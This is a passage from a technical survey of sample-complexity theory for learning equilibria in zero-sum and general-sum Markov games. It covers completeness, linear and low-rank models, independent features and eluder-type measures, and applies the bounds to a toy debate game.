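of its equilibrium value against a best response. Here $d$ is the Bellman-eluder dimension, a measure of how often prediction errors can surprise the learner, which for complete linear classes is roughly the number of features. With $H=8$ and $d=100$ the multiplier is 80. To keep the second term below 0.1, the two errors together would have to stay below 0.00125, even if the hidden constant were 1. Both errors are also maxima over all states and actions. A network that predicts debates well on average but is off by 0.1 on one strange transcript has an error of 0.1 as far as this theorem is concerned. That is harsh, though perhaps less unreasonable in a game than elsewhere,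 because an opponent has every reason to steer toward the strange transcript.

### Recent work on weakening completeness

Some work from 2025 and 2026 tries to do without completeness, at least for a single agent. In the diverging example above, the data came equally from both states, although the process spends nearly all its time in the second. If only 10% of the weight falls on the first state, the growth factor drops from $1.2\gamma$ to about $1.03\gamma$, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the iteration converges. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) builds on this effect by weighting the data according to where the policy under evaluation leads. One term in its error bound is the error in the weights times the smaller of the completeness error and a multiple of the ordinary approximation error, so a failure of completeness adds little to the bound when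 the weights are accurate.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) proves, without assuming completeness, that its estimates are calibrated, which roughly means they are right on average among cases with the same prediction. A further bound that relies on one-step backups still contains a completeness error. The corresponding bound for full returns does not, because predicting the final payoff of a fixed pair of policies from a transcript is ordinary supervised learning.

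Other researchers keep the completeness assumption and look for faster algorithms. With linear features, completeness is enough for sample-efficient learning from sufficiently exploratory data, but *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) describes an apparent gap between what can be learned from the data and what can be computed in reasonable time. The usual exploration bonus is quadratic in the features, and its Bellman backup is not linear. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions.

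Occupancy weighting does not extend to games in any obvious way, because it requires knowing which states the policies in question will reach. To evaluate a policy against a best response, the learner would need the states that best response leads to, but the best response is part of what the learner has to compute.

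## Linear and low-rank Markov games

One way to guarantee completeness is to make an assumption about the game instead of the function class. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features, every Bellman backup is also linear in those features, and the number of episodes needed to approach an equilibrium does not depend on the number of states.

### Linear transitions make every backup linear

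Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, study two-player zero-sum Markov games in which both players see the state and move at the same time. A known feature map assigns a vector $\phi(s,a,b)$ of length $d$ to each state and pair of actions. At every step $h$,

$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\psi_h(s').$$

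The learner does not know the vector $\theta_h$ or the vectors $\psi_h(s')$, one for each possible next state $s'$. To fix the scale, the definition also requires $\phi$ to have norm at most 1, and $\theta_h$ and the sum of all the $\psi_h(s')$ to each have norm at most $\sqrt d$.

If the entries of $\phi$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, one can view the transition for each pair of actions as a mixture of $d$ fixed probability distributions over next states, with the features as the weights.

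Now take any function $V$ of the next state and back it up by one step:

$$r_h+\mathbb E[V(s')]=\phi^{\top}\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\phi^{\top}\psi_h(s')\,V(s')$$
$$\phantom{r_h+\mathbb E[V(s')]}=\phi^{\top}\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\psi_h(s')\Big).$$

The bracket is a vector of length $d$ that doesn't depend on the state or the actions, so the backup is linear in $\phi$. The derivation works for any $V$, such as the value of a matrix game or the value of a policy against a best response, so realizability and completeness both hold exactly, including the parts that concern induced policies. The learner only needs the bracket, so it never has to estimate the many vectors $\psi_h(s')$.

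This is a much stronger assumption than completeness, as the toy debate with additive argument strengths shows. The class of functions that add up one number for each argument made so far is complete with 80 features, because the best next argument is the same after every transcript, so maximizing or minimizing over it only adds a constant. But the transitions are not linear in 80 features. Each pair of a transcript and a next argument leads to a different new transcript, so the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each pair and a column for each new transcript, has rank equal to the number of new transcripts. A linear model with $d$ features can only represent a table of rank at most $d$. Since there are $10^7$ transcripts after the seventh turn, a linear model of this debate needs at least $10^7$ features.

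### Optimistic value iteration

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration, controls both players. Before each episode it works backward from the last step. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. It fits two linear functions to the data from earlier episodes by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. One function predicts $r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')$ and the other predicts $r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')$, where $\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\underline V_{h+1}$ are the upper and lower bounds it has just computed for the following step.
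2. It adds a bonus to the first prediction and subtracts the same bonus from the second. The bonus is $\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over all earlier visits to step $h$. The results, cut off at $\pm H$, are $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$.
3. At a given state, it treats $\overline Q_h$ as the max-player's payoff matrix and $\underline Q_h$ as the min-player's, and computes a coarse correlated equilibrium $\sigma$ of this pair.
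4. It sets $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ under $\sigma$.

The players then play the episode, drawing their actions jointly from $\sigma$ at each state they reach. The regressions use only visited states, so the algorithm never has to go through every state.

In a table, where each feature vector has a single 1, the bonus after $n$ visits to an entry is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$. With general features, each visit also lowers the bonus for other situations whose features point in a similar direction.

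A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over both players' actions from which neither player gains by committing in advance to a single action. For the two matrices here, this means that for all $a'$ and $b'$,

$$\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\overline Q(a,b)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{b\sim\sigma_2}\,\overline Q(a',b),\qquad \mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\underline Q(a,b)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_1}\,\underline Q(a,b'),$$

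where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the players' own parts of $\sigma$. The game is zero-sum, but the two matrices differ wherever the learner is uncertain, so this subproblem is not.

It would seem simpler to solve two zero-sum games, one in which the max-player uses $\overline Q$ and one in which the min-player uses $\underline Q$. Suppose a one-step game has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
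| Up | 0.5, known to within 0.1 | 0.5, known exactly |
| Down | 1, but known only to lie between 0 and 1 | 0, known exactly |

With the upper bounds as payoffs, the max-player chooses Up, which guarantees it 0.5. With the lower bounds, the min-player chooses Left, which limits its loss to 0.4. The bounds for Up–Left are 0.6 and 0.4, so the learner would conclude that exploitability is at most 0.2. The true exploitability is 0.5, because the max-player could get 1 by playing Down against Left, while the min-player can't reduce the payoff of Up below 0.5. More episodes narrow the bounds on Up–Left but don't correct the mistake, because the players keep choosing Up and Left and the learner never observes the payoff of Down–Left.

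Every coarse correlated equilibrium of the two matrices gives Down–Left some probability, so the learner does find out. More generally, the first inequality above guarantees that $\overline V$ is at least what a best response could earn against the min-player's policy, and the second guarantees that $\underline V$ is at most what the max-player's policy earns against a best response. The difference between the bounds is therefore at least the exploitability. A Nash equilibrium of the two matrices would also satisfy both inequalities, but no efficient method is known for finding one when the game isn't zero-sum, whereas a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

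The payoffs of coarse correlated equilibria can change sharply when the two matrices barely change. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a change of $\eta$ in the matrices changes the payoffs by $1+\eta$. This breaks the usual proof. Because the regression targets depend on the same data as the regression, the proof has to control the errors for a whole grid of possible value functions at once, and a function close to a grid point could still lead to a very different equilibrium value. The algorithm therefore rounds the two matrices to the grid before it computes the equilibrium. An equilibrium of the rounded matrices satisfies the inequalities for the original ones to within $2\eta$.

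The theorem assumes rewards between $-1$ and 1. Let $\iota=\log(2dKH/p)$ for $K$ episodes, and let $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ be the two players' own parts of the joint policy in episode $k$. With $\beta=cdH\sqrt\iota$ for a suitable constant $c$, and a grid error of $1/(KH)$, the following holds with probability at least $1-p$ for some constant $C$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Expl}(\mu^k,\nu^k)\ \le\ C\,\iota\,\sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

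In terms of the total number of steps $T=KH$, this bound is the $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ in the paper's abstract. When every episode starts from the same state, the learner can return the pair of policies with the smallest difference between its bounds. After about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, that pair has exploitability at most $\varepsilon$. The learner does not need to average policies, and it obtains an explicit bound on the exploitability of the pair it returns.

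For $d=100$, $H=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $4.1\times10^{11}$ episodes. If a game gives a reward only at the end, and that reward is at most 1, its values are at most 1 instead of $H$. Redoing the proof with that range should remove a factor of $H^2$, which leaves $6.4\times10^9$ episodes.

In a turn-based game, step 3 reduces to choosing the action with the highest $\overline Q$ or the lowest $\underline Q$, and the same bound holds. But the running time is polynomial in the number of actions, so a debater choosing among $10^{470}$ statements can't compare them all. If the learner controls only the max-player, it needs only the upper bounds and can solve an ordinary zero-sum matrix game at each state. Its total shortfall from the equilibrium value satisfies the same bound, whatever the opponent does.

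### Linear mixtures

Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, use features that also depend on the next state:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_{h,i}\,\phi_i(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The learner knows every $\phi_i$ and all the rewards, so only $d$ numbers per step are unknown. Neither model contains the other.

The toy debate's transitions need $10^7$ features in a linear game, but the debate is also a linear mixture game with $d=81$ and $H=9$. A debater already knows how the transcript changes, because adding an argument to it involves no uncertainty, so one feature can represent this rule. The only unknown is the judge's verdict, which we can treat as a final transition to "win" or "loss", with a known payoff one step later. The 80 argument strengths supply the other features.

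The algorithm, Nash-UCRL, relies on the fact that for any $V$ the expected next value is $\theta_h\cdot\phi_V$, where $\phi_V=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s')$. The learner can compute $\phi_V$, so it estimates $\theta_h$ by regressing observed next values on it. It gives less weight to observations whose next value has a high estimated variance, and then forms upper and lower bounds and computes coarse correlated equilibria as before. The total exploitability over $T$ steps is at most of order

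$$\sqrt{d^2H^2+dH^3}\,\sqrt T+d^2H^3+d^3H^2,$$

up to logarithms. When $d\ge H$ and $T\ge d^4H^2$, this simplifies to $dH\sqrt T$. The number of episodes needed for exploitability $\varepsilon$ is about $(d^2H^3+dH^4)/\varepsilon^2$.

Chen and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a linear mixture game on which the expected total is at least of order $dH\sqrt T$, provided that $d\ge4$, $H\ge3$ and the number of episodes is large enough. The second player's actions have no effect in that game, so this is also a lower bound for a single learner. Since the upper bound for two-player games matches it up to logarithmic factors, an opponent makes learning in this model harder by at most those factors. They argue that the same lower bound holds for linear games, which would mean that the bound of Xie and colleagues is too large by at most a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. The corresponding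 factor in the number of episodes needed is $dH$, or 800 in the example above.

They also write that the earlier algorithm needs memory exponential in $d$ to store its grid. This seems mistaken, because Xie and colleagues describe how to find a nearby grid point without storing the grid, by rounding the parameters one coordinate at a time.

For the toy debate with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mixture bound gives $5.3\times10^8$ episodes. The tabular formula gave $1.1\times10^{10}$, and random play with a separate estimate for each argument needed only 580,000 debates. Random play works only because every argument keeps coming up and has the same effect wherever it appears, whereas Nash-UCRL must handle mixture games whose informative states are hard to reach.

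Computation is a bigger obstacle. To compute $\phi_V$ at a transcript, the learner needs the values of all transcripts that can follow, which in turn depend on the values of their successors. In the toy debate, the learner must go through $10^8$ complete debates before each episode, and with natural language such enumeration is impossible. Chen and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for features of a special product form, and only given a procedure that computes the sum over next states.

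### When the learner must find the features

Both models so far assume that somebody has supplied the right features. In *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, Ni, Song and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption. A low-rank Markov game has the same form as a linear one,

$$P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\phi^\star_h(s,\mathbf a)^{\top}w^\star_h(s'),$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the joint action of all players, but the learner knows neither factor. It has a finite list of candidates for $\phi^\star_h$ and another for $w^\star_h$, and the assumption is that the true factors are on these lists. This is realizability of the transition model, a stronger requirement than realizability of the values.

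In each round, the learner follows its current policy up to step $h$ and then draws a joint action uniformly at random. It collects a second set of data in which the previous joint action is random too. It then picks the pair of factors with the highest likelihood on all the data so far. The learned features replace the known ones used before and determine a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The learner adds this bonus to every player's reward in the estimated game and computes an equilibrium of the result. At the end, it returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap.

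With $N$ candidate models and $A$ joint actions, the number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{H^6d^4A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{HdAN}{\delta\varepsilon}\right).$$

Two players with ten actions each have $A=100$ joint actions. With $d=100$, $H=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is $2.6\times10^{19}$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 64 million times the bound for known features.

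The factor $A^2$ comes from the random actions. It is tolerable with ten actions, but a debater who picks statements at random from all strings of 100 tokens will almost never write a sentence. The theorem also assumes two procedures, one that finds the most likely model on the list and one that solves the estimated game, which is why Ni and colleagues call the method "oracle-efficient". With neural networks, finding the most likely model is a nonconvex optimization problem that gradient descent is not guaranteed to solve.

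A second version of the algorithm needs only the list of candidate features. It searches for features that linearly predict the backups of a set of test functions, with the usual correction for random transitions. Its guarantee covers block Markov games, in which each observation reveals exactly one of a small number of hidden states, but the mapping from observations to states is initially unknown. For $m$ players, the bound grows to $H^6d^4A^3m/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

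Ni and colleagues tested a neural version on random zero-sum block games with three hidden states, two players and three actions per player. They measured exploitability by training an exploiter against one of the final policies, and their baseline was a deep Q-network trained by fictitious self-play. In three games with three steps, average exploitability was between 0.0004 and 0.0032 for their method and between 0.009 and 0.088 for the baseline. In three games with ten steps, it was between 0.006 and 0.078 for their method and between 0.032 and 0.273 for the baseline. Their method had the lower average in all six games, but in the hardest game its spread was 0.156, twice its average. These games have only three hidden states, so a tabular method could handle them once the learner had decoded the observations.

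Learning the features doesn't reduce the rank of a debate's transitions, because the rank is a property of the game. Any low-rank description of the toy debate therefore still needs $d\ge10^7$.

### Features for each player separately

A joint feature vector describes the actions of all players at once. To represent an arbitrary game with $S$ states, it needs one entry for every state and joint action, so $d=S\cdot A_1\cdots A_m$. With ten players and ten actions each, that is $10^{10}$ entries per state. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of multiagents.

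The alternative is to give player $i$ its own features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$, which omit the other players' actions. In the same game, each player then needs only ten entries per state. Player $i$ estimates the value of its own action, averaged over the other players' current policies.

This average changes whenever the other players change their policies. In the covered-coin game, the min-player loses 0.3 on average by guessing tails while the max-player shows heads 70% of the time. If the max-player switches to 40%, the same guess loses 0.6 on average, and all the min-player's earlier data are misleading. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) addresses this with policy replay, in which the learner stores old policies instead of old data. At each new stage, the learner reruns the stored policies to reach a wide range of states, then has all players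 use their current policies from there, so that the new data describe the current opponents.

Within each stage, the players hold their policies fixed long enough to estimate the payoffs of all their actions from many samples. Each player can then use a simple regret-minimizing rule designed for players who see what every action would have earned. The repeated sampling makes the number of episodes grow like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

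Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, independently found a similar method whose sample complexity grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their players explore with uniformly random actions, which multiplies the sample complexity by the fifth power of the number of actions. Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, removed this factor while keeping the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. The earlier analysis needed a fixed upper bound on how far each new policy is from equilibrium. Dai, Cui and Du showed that a random estimate of this gap is enough if it is rarely too low and is small on average, and they added action-dependent bonuses to cover occasional extreme errors.

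*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2024) gets a smaller bound by using local access to the game. Local access lets the learner return to any state it has visited and try any action there, while online access only lets it play episodes from the start. Each player keeps a core set of state–action pairs whose features cover the directions seen so far. When play reaches a state that some player's core set doesn't cover, that player adds new pairs and all players restart learning. Local access, like a simulator, is easy to provide in a text game.

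In the table, $A$ is the number of joint actions, $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any one player has, $N$ is the number of candidate models, and CCE stands for coarse correlated equilibrium. In the last four rows, $d$ is the dimension of a single player's feature vector.

| Source | Features | Samples, up to constants and other logarithms | Growth with the number of actions | Access | Equilibrium |
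|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | joint | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | only through $d$ | online | Nash, two-player zero-sum |
| Chen and colleagues | joint | $(d^2H^3+dH^4)/\varepsilon^2$ | only through $d$ | online | Nash, two-player zero-sum |
| Ni and colleagues | joint, learned | $H^6d^4A^2\log^2 N/\varepsilon^2$ | square of the joint number | online | Nash or CCE |
| Cui and colleagues | per player | $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ | logarithmic | online | CCE |
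| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | per player | $m^2H^6d^4A_{\max}^5/\varepsilon^2$ | fifth power | online | CCE |
| Dai and colleagues | per player | $m^4H^6d^5\log S/\varepsilon^2$ | logarithmic | online | CCE |
| Fan and colleagues | per player | $m^2H^6d^3\min\{\log S/d,\ A_{\max}\}/\varepsilon^2$ | at most linear | local | CCE |

A coarse correlated equilibrium is in general weaker than a Nash equilibrium, but in a two-player zero-sum game its marginal policies form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the joint policy $\sigma$ gives the max-player value $v$, and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Then a best response to $\sigma_2$ earns at most $v+\varepsilon$, and a best response to $\sigma_1$ leaves the max-player with at least $v-\varepsilon$. If the players use the marginals $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ independently, their exploitability is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.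 All four per-player results thus also give approximate Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Halving $\varepsilon$ to offset the factor of 2 multiplies the number of samples by 4, or by 16 in the result of Cui and colleagues.

Two players gain little from separate features, however. With ten actions each, a joint table has 100 entries per state, compared with 10 for each player separately. If the players take turns, only one player's action matters at a time, so separate features save nothing. At $d=100$, $H=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound of Wang and colleagues for two players with ten actions each is about $10^{21}$ episodes, compared with $4.1\times10^{11}$ for joint features of the same length. The factor $\log S$ is only about 7,600, even with $10^{3290}$ transcripts before the last of eight 100-token turns.

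Per-player features also need a more delicate assumption, that a player's backups are linear in its own features for any next-step value function whenever the other players use policies from a restricted set. Wang and colleagues use the set of policies that pick the action with the highest value under some linear function. If linearity had to hold against all policies, the game would be "essentially tabular", in their words. To see why, suppose an opponent changes its policy at a single state where its choice matters. Player $i$'s values for the current step then change only at that state. The old and new values are both linear in the features, so their difference is too. Differences that are each nonzero at a different single state are linearly independent, and a space of dimension $d$ contains at most $d$ linearly independent functions, so the opponent's choice can matter in at most $d$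 states.

Cui and colleagues allow the assumption to fail slightly. They measure the failure by the error of the best linear fit, averaged over the states a policy reaches and summed over the steps, and their guarantee worsens in proportion to this error. This measure is milder than the one in *The Power of Exploiter*, which takes the maximum error over all states, but it still takes the worst case over policies.

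Restricting the opponents' policies is still not enough to make these theorems useful for debate. The assumption must hold for every next-step value function, including one that assigns an unrelated number to each transcript. When a debater adds a statement to a transcript, the backup of such a function is the number assigned to the new transcript, so the features would have to represent arbitrary functions of transcripts. For the toy debate, this again requires millions of features. The additive class needs only 80 because it is complete only for its own members.

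## General function classes and the cost of exploration

Completeness alone cannot guarantee fast learning, because a learner with a small, correct and complete class can still need a very long time to find the data that distinguish its members. Such a guarantee would have covered nonlinear classes, and also the toy debate, whose additive class is complete with 80 features even though the debate's transitions are not linear in them.

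Suppose a game has a single decision, in which the max-player picks one of $10^8$ complete debates, and the min-player's moves have no effect. The function class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each debate, the function that is 1 on that debate and 0 on all others. If the true function is one of these, realizability holds, and completeness holds too because the only backup is the reward itself. The logarithm of the size of the class is about 18. By the earlier Hoeffding calculation, about 1,100 debates from a fixed source are enough to measure every function's error rate on that source to within 0.1. But to win, a player has to find the one winning debate, and each failed attempt rules out only one function.

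### Eluder dimension

The eluder dimension counts how often a learner can fail in this way. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013, and Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a version that is never larger than the original. Fix the true function $f^\star$ and a scale $\varepsilon$, and look for a sequence of points and functions $(x_1,f_1),\dots,(x_m,f_m)$ such that for every $i$

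$$|f_i(x_i)-f^\star(x_i)|>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^\star(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

Each $f_i$ fits $f^\star$ on all earlier points but is wrong at $x_i$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all $f^\star$ in the class and all scales of at least $\varepsilon$. In the game with one winning debate, it is $10^8$.

For linear functions it is small. With a single feature, where $f(x)=\theta x$, $|\theta|\le R$, $|x|\le1$ and $f^\star=0$, the two conditions together require $x_i^2>\sum_{j<i}x_j^2$, so each surprise more than doubles the running sum of squares. The sum starts above $(\varepsilon/R)^2$, since a smaller $x_1$ could not produce an error of $\varepsilon$. The sequence therefore has at most $2+2\log_2(R/\varepsilon)$ surprises, which is eight when $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. For $d$ features, Li and colleagues give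 upper and lower bounds of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$.

Optimistic algorithms turn this count into a bound on the number of bad episodes. They act on the most favorable function that still fits their data. If the outcome is as good as predicted, the action was close to the best available. Otherwise the outcome is a surprise, which can happen only a limited number of times.

### The multi-agent Bellman-eluder dimension

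In a game with several steps, the learner can't compare an estimate with the true value directly, only with the estimate's own Bellman backup. The difference between the estimate and its backup is called the Bellman residual. *The Power of Exploiter* therefore counts surprises about residuals, over distributions as well as single points, because a policy produces a distribution of situations.

A distribution $\rho$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$ if some function $g$ in the class of residuals satisfies

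$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[g]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\big|\mathbb E_{\rho}[g]\big|>\varepsilon .$$

The distributional eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of all earlier ones, at some common scale no smaller than $\varepsilon$. The multi-agent Bellman-eluder dimension applies this to the residuals

$$f_h-\mathcal T^{\mu_g}_h f_{h+1},\qquad f,g\in\mathcal F,$$

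where $\mathcal T^{\mu_g}$ is the backup for the policy that $g$ induces, evaluated against the most damaging reply. At each step one computes the dimension twice, once for single points and once for the distributions that policies from the class generate, and keeps the smaller number. The final value is the largest over all steps.

If the class is linear in $d$ features and contains all these backups, every residual is also linear, and the dimension is at most of order $d\log(1+R/\varepsilon)$. For a table, the dimension is at most the number of entries, up to a logarithmic factor. A variant of the measure covers games whose many observations reflect only $m$ underlying states. This variant is at most of order $m\log(1+1/\varepsilon)$, but using it requires the algorithm to try random actions, which multiplies the sample bound by the number of joint actions.

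### Golf_with_Exploiter

The algorithm in *The Power of Exploiter* extends GOLF, an earlier method for a single agent. It learns a policy for the max-player, the "main player", and uses the min-player to look for weaknesses in it. The confidence set $\mathcal C$ starts out as the whole class $\mathcal F$. Episode $k$ then goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses the function $f^k\in\mathcal C$ with the highest equilibrium value at the start of the game. This value is $\overline V^k$, and the main player's policy $\mu^k$ is the equilibrium policy that $f^k$ induces.
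2. The learner builds a second confidence set from the same data, this time for the value of $\mu^k$ against a best response. From it, the learner chooses the function $\tilde f^k$ with the lowest value at the start, $\underline V^k$. The exploiter's policy $\nu^k$ is the best reply to $\mu^k$ according to $\tilde f^k$.
3. If $\overline V^k-\underline V^k$ is below a threshold $\Delta$, the learner returns $\mu^k$.
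4. Otherwise the two policies play an episode, and the learner adds it to the data.
5. The learner updates $\mathcal C$, keeping only functions that pass a test at every step $h$:

$$L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in\mathcal G_h}L_h(g,f_{h+1})+\beta,\qquad L_h(g,f_{h+1})=\sum\big[g(s,a,b)-r-V_{f,h+1}(s')\big]^2 .$$

The sum runs over all data for that step. To correct for random transitions, the test compares $f_h$ with the best fit in the helper class. When realizability and completeness hold exactly, a slack $\beta$ of order $\log(KH|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, keeps the true value function in $\mathcal C$ with high probability.

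Matching pennies shows what the exploiter adds. Suppose the class contains the true payoffs and one false matrix:

| | Guess heads | Guess tails |
|---|---|---|
| Show heads | 1 (true: 1) | 0.7 (true: 0) |
| Show tails | 0 (true: 0) | 0.5 (true: 1) |

The false matrix has the higher value, 0.7 against 0.5, so the main player starts by always showing heads. If its opponent always guessed heads, the main player would win every game and the false matrix would always fit the data. The exploiter looks for the worst outcome consistent with the data. Under the true matrix, always showing heads earns 0 against a guess of tails, so the exploiter guesses tails. Each such game adds $0.7^2=0.49$ to the false matrix's loss, which soon exceeds the slack, leaving only the true matrix. The main player then randomizes evenly, and both estimates equal 0.5.

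In general, $\overline V^k$ is at least the equilibrium value, and $\underline V^k$ is at most what $\mu^k$ earns against a best response. The gap between them therefore bounds how much the main player can lose. Expanding both values step by step along the episode gives

$$\overline V^k-\underline V^k\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\mu^k,\nu^k}\Big[\big(f^k_h-\mathcal T_hf^k_{h+1}\big)-\big(\tilde f^k_h-\mathcal T^{\mu^k}_h\tilde f^k_{h+1}\big)\Big].$$

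Both functions passed their tests, so their residuals are small on the earlier episodes. A large gap means that a residual is large under the new pair of policies, which is a surprise, and the Bellman-eluder dimension $d$ limits how many of these can occur. Under realizability and completeness, some $\mu^k$ meets the stopping condition and is within order $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value against a best response once

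$$K\ge C\,\frac{H^2d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{H|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|d}{\varepsilon}.$$

A second run with the roles reversed gives a policy for the min-player, and the exploitability of the pair is at most the sum of the two errors.

The bound multiplies the dimension $d$, which measures how hard it is to explore, by a logarithm, which measures how hard it is to tell functions apart on given data. In a linear class, both are roughly the number of features, which gives the $H^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ quoted earlier. For the toy debate, with 80 features, $H=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $4.1\times10^7$ episodes.

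### Optimistic closure

The method of Xie and colleagues uses separate upper and lower bounds at every state. *The Power of Exploiter* points out that this relies on a strong condition, optimistic closure: the pointwise maximum

$$\bar f(s,a,b)=\max_{f\in\mathcal C}f(s,a,b)$$

must itself belong to the confidence set, and so must the pointwise minimum. Tables satisfy this because their entries can vary independently. Games with linear transitions cause no trouble either, since the backup of any function whatsoever is linear there.

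The additive class for the toy debate does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the data leave two candidates. One adds 0.1 for a certain argument at turn 1 and nothing for another at turn 3, and the other does the reverse. Their pointwise maximum adds 0.1 if one or both arguments appear, but an additive function that adds 0.1 for each argument alone must add 0.2 for both.

*The Power of Exploiter* shows that without closure, there may be no pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing both its policy and its choice of function from $\mathcal C$. Its example is rock-paper-scissors with a confidence set that contains the true matrix and six others, each of which makes one win or loss larger by 0.1. A player who mixes between two actions must be indifferent between them under the matrix it has chosen. But each favorable matrix raises the payoff of only one action, so the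 player could do better by choosing the matrix that favors the other. Each player would therefore have to play a single action, and in rock-paper-scissors two fixed actions are never best responses to each other.

Golf_with_Exploiter avoids the problem because it never combines functions. It picks one function from the class based on its value at the start of the game, and a separate one for the exploiter.

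### Other ways to explore

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2021) developed a similar theory at the same time in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They first consider a learner that controls only the max-player. For this setting they define the minimax eluder dimension, $d_{\mathrm{ME}}$, which uses only residuals of the Nash backup, $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$, and evaluates them only at single points, because the learner can't choose the distributions, which also depend on the opponent. The total shortfall from the equilibrium value over $K$ episodes is at most of order $H\sqrt{K\,d_{\mathrm{ME}}\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class. With linear features, this is better than the bound of Xie and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

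When the learner controls both players, the value-based algorithm of Huang and colleagues keeps a set of plausible pairs, each a policy and a value function. It picks the pair with the highest value, holds that policy fixed, and then picks the function that gives the policy the lowest value. They call this "alternate optimism", and the second choice serves the same purpose as the exploiter. They compare their guarantee with that of *The Power of Exploiter* and find the two on a par if the candidate policies are those that the value functions induce.

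The policy class can also be chosen separately, but the guarantee then covers only deviations within that class. A debater trained this way could have a gap of zero and still lose to a reply outside the class.

*A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) explores by random sampling instead of maximization. Its complexity measure, a "decoupling coefficient", is small whenever the Bellman-eluder dimension is small, up to a factor of $H$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider opponents who adapt to the learner in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*. They obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ under an eluder-type condition, even when the comparison accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

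### Upper and lower bounds from one measure

A problem can have a large eluder dimension and still be easy. Take $n$ points in a row and payoff functions that are 0 before some point and 1 from that point on, together with the zero function. If the true function is zero, a learner that tries the points from left to right can wrongly expect a payoff of 1 at every point, so the eluder dimension is $n$. But a learner that tries the last point first gets the highest available payoff immediately, whichever function is true.

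Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use a measure that gives lower bounds as well. They assume a class $\mathcal M$ of complete models of the game that contains the true one. In a debate where both sides see everything, the rules for extending the transcript are known, so a model class is just a list of candidate judges. Let $\mathrm{Expl}_M(\pi)$ be the exploitability of the joint policy $\pi$ in model $M$, and let $D^2_{\mathrm H}$ be the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different two distributions of observations are. For a reference model $\overline M$ and a scale $\alpha$, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient is

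$$\mathrm{dec}_\alpha(\mathcal M,\overline M)=\inf_{p,q}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}[\mathrm{Expl}_M(\pi)]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[D^2_{\mathrm H}(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi))\big]\le\alpha^2\Big\}.$$

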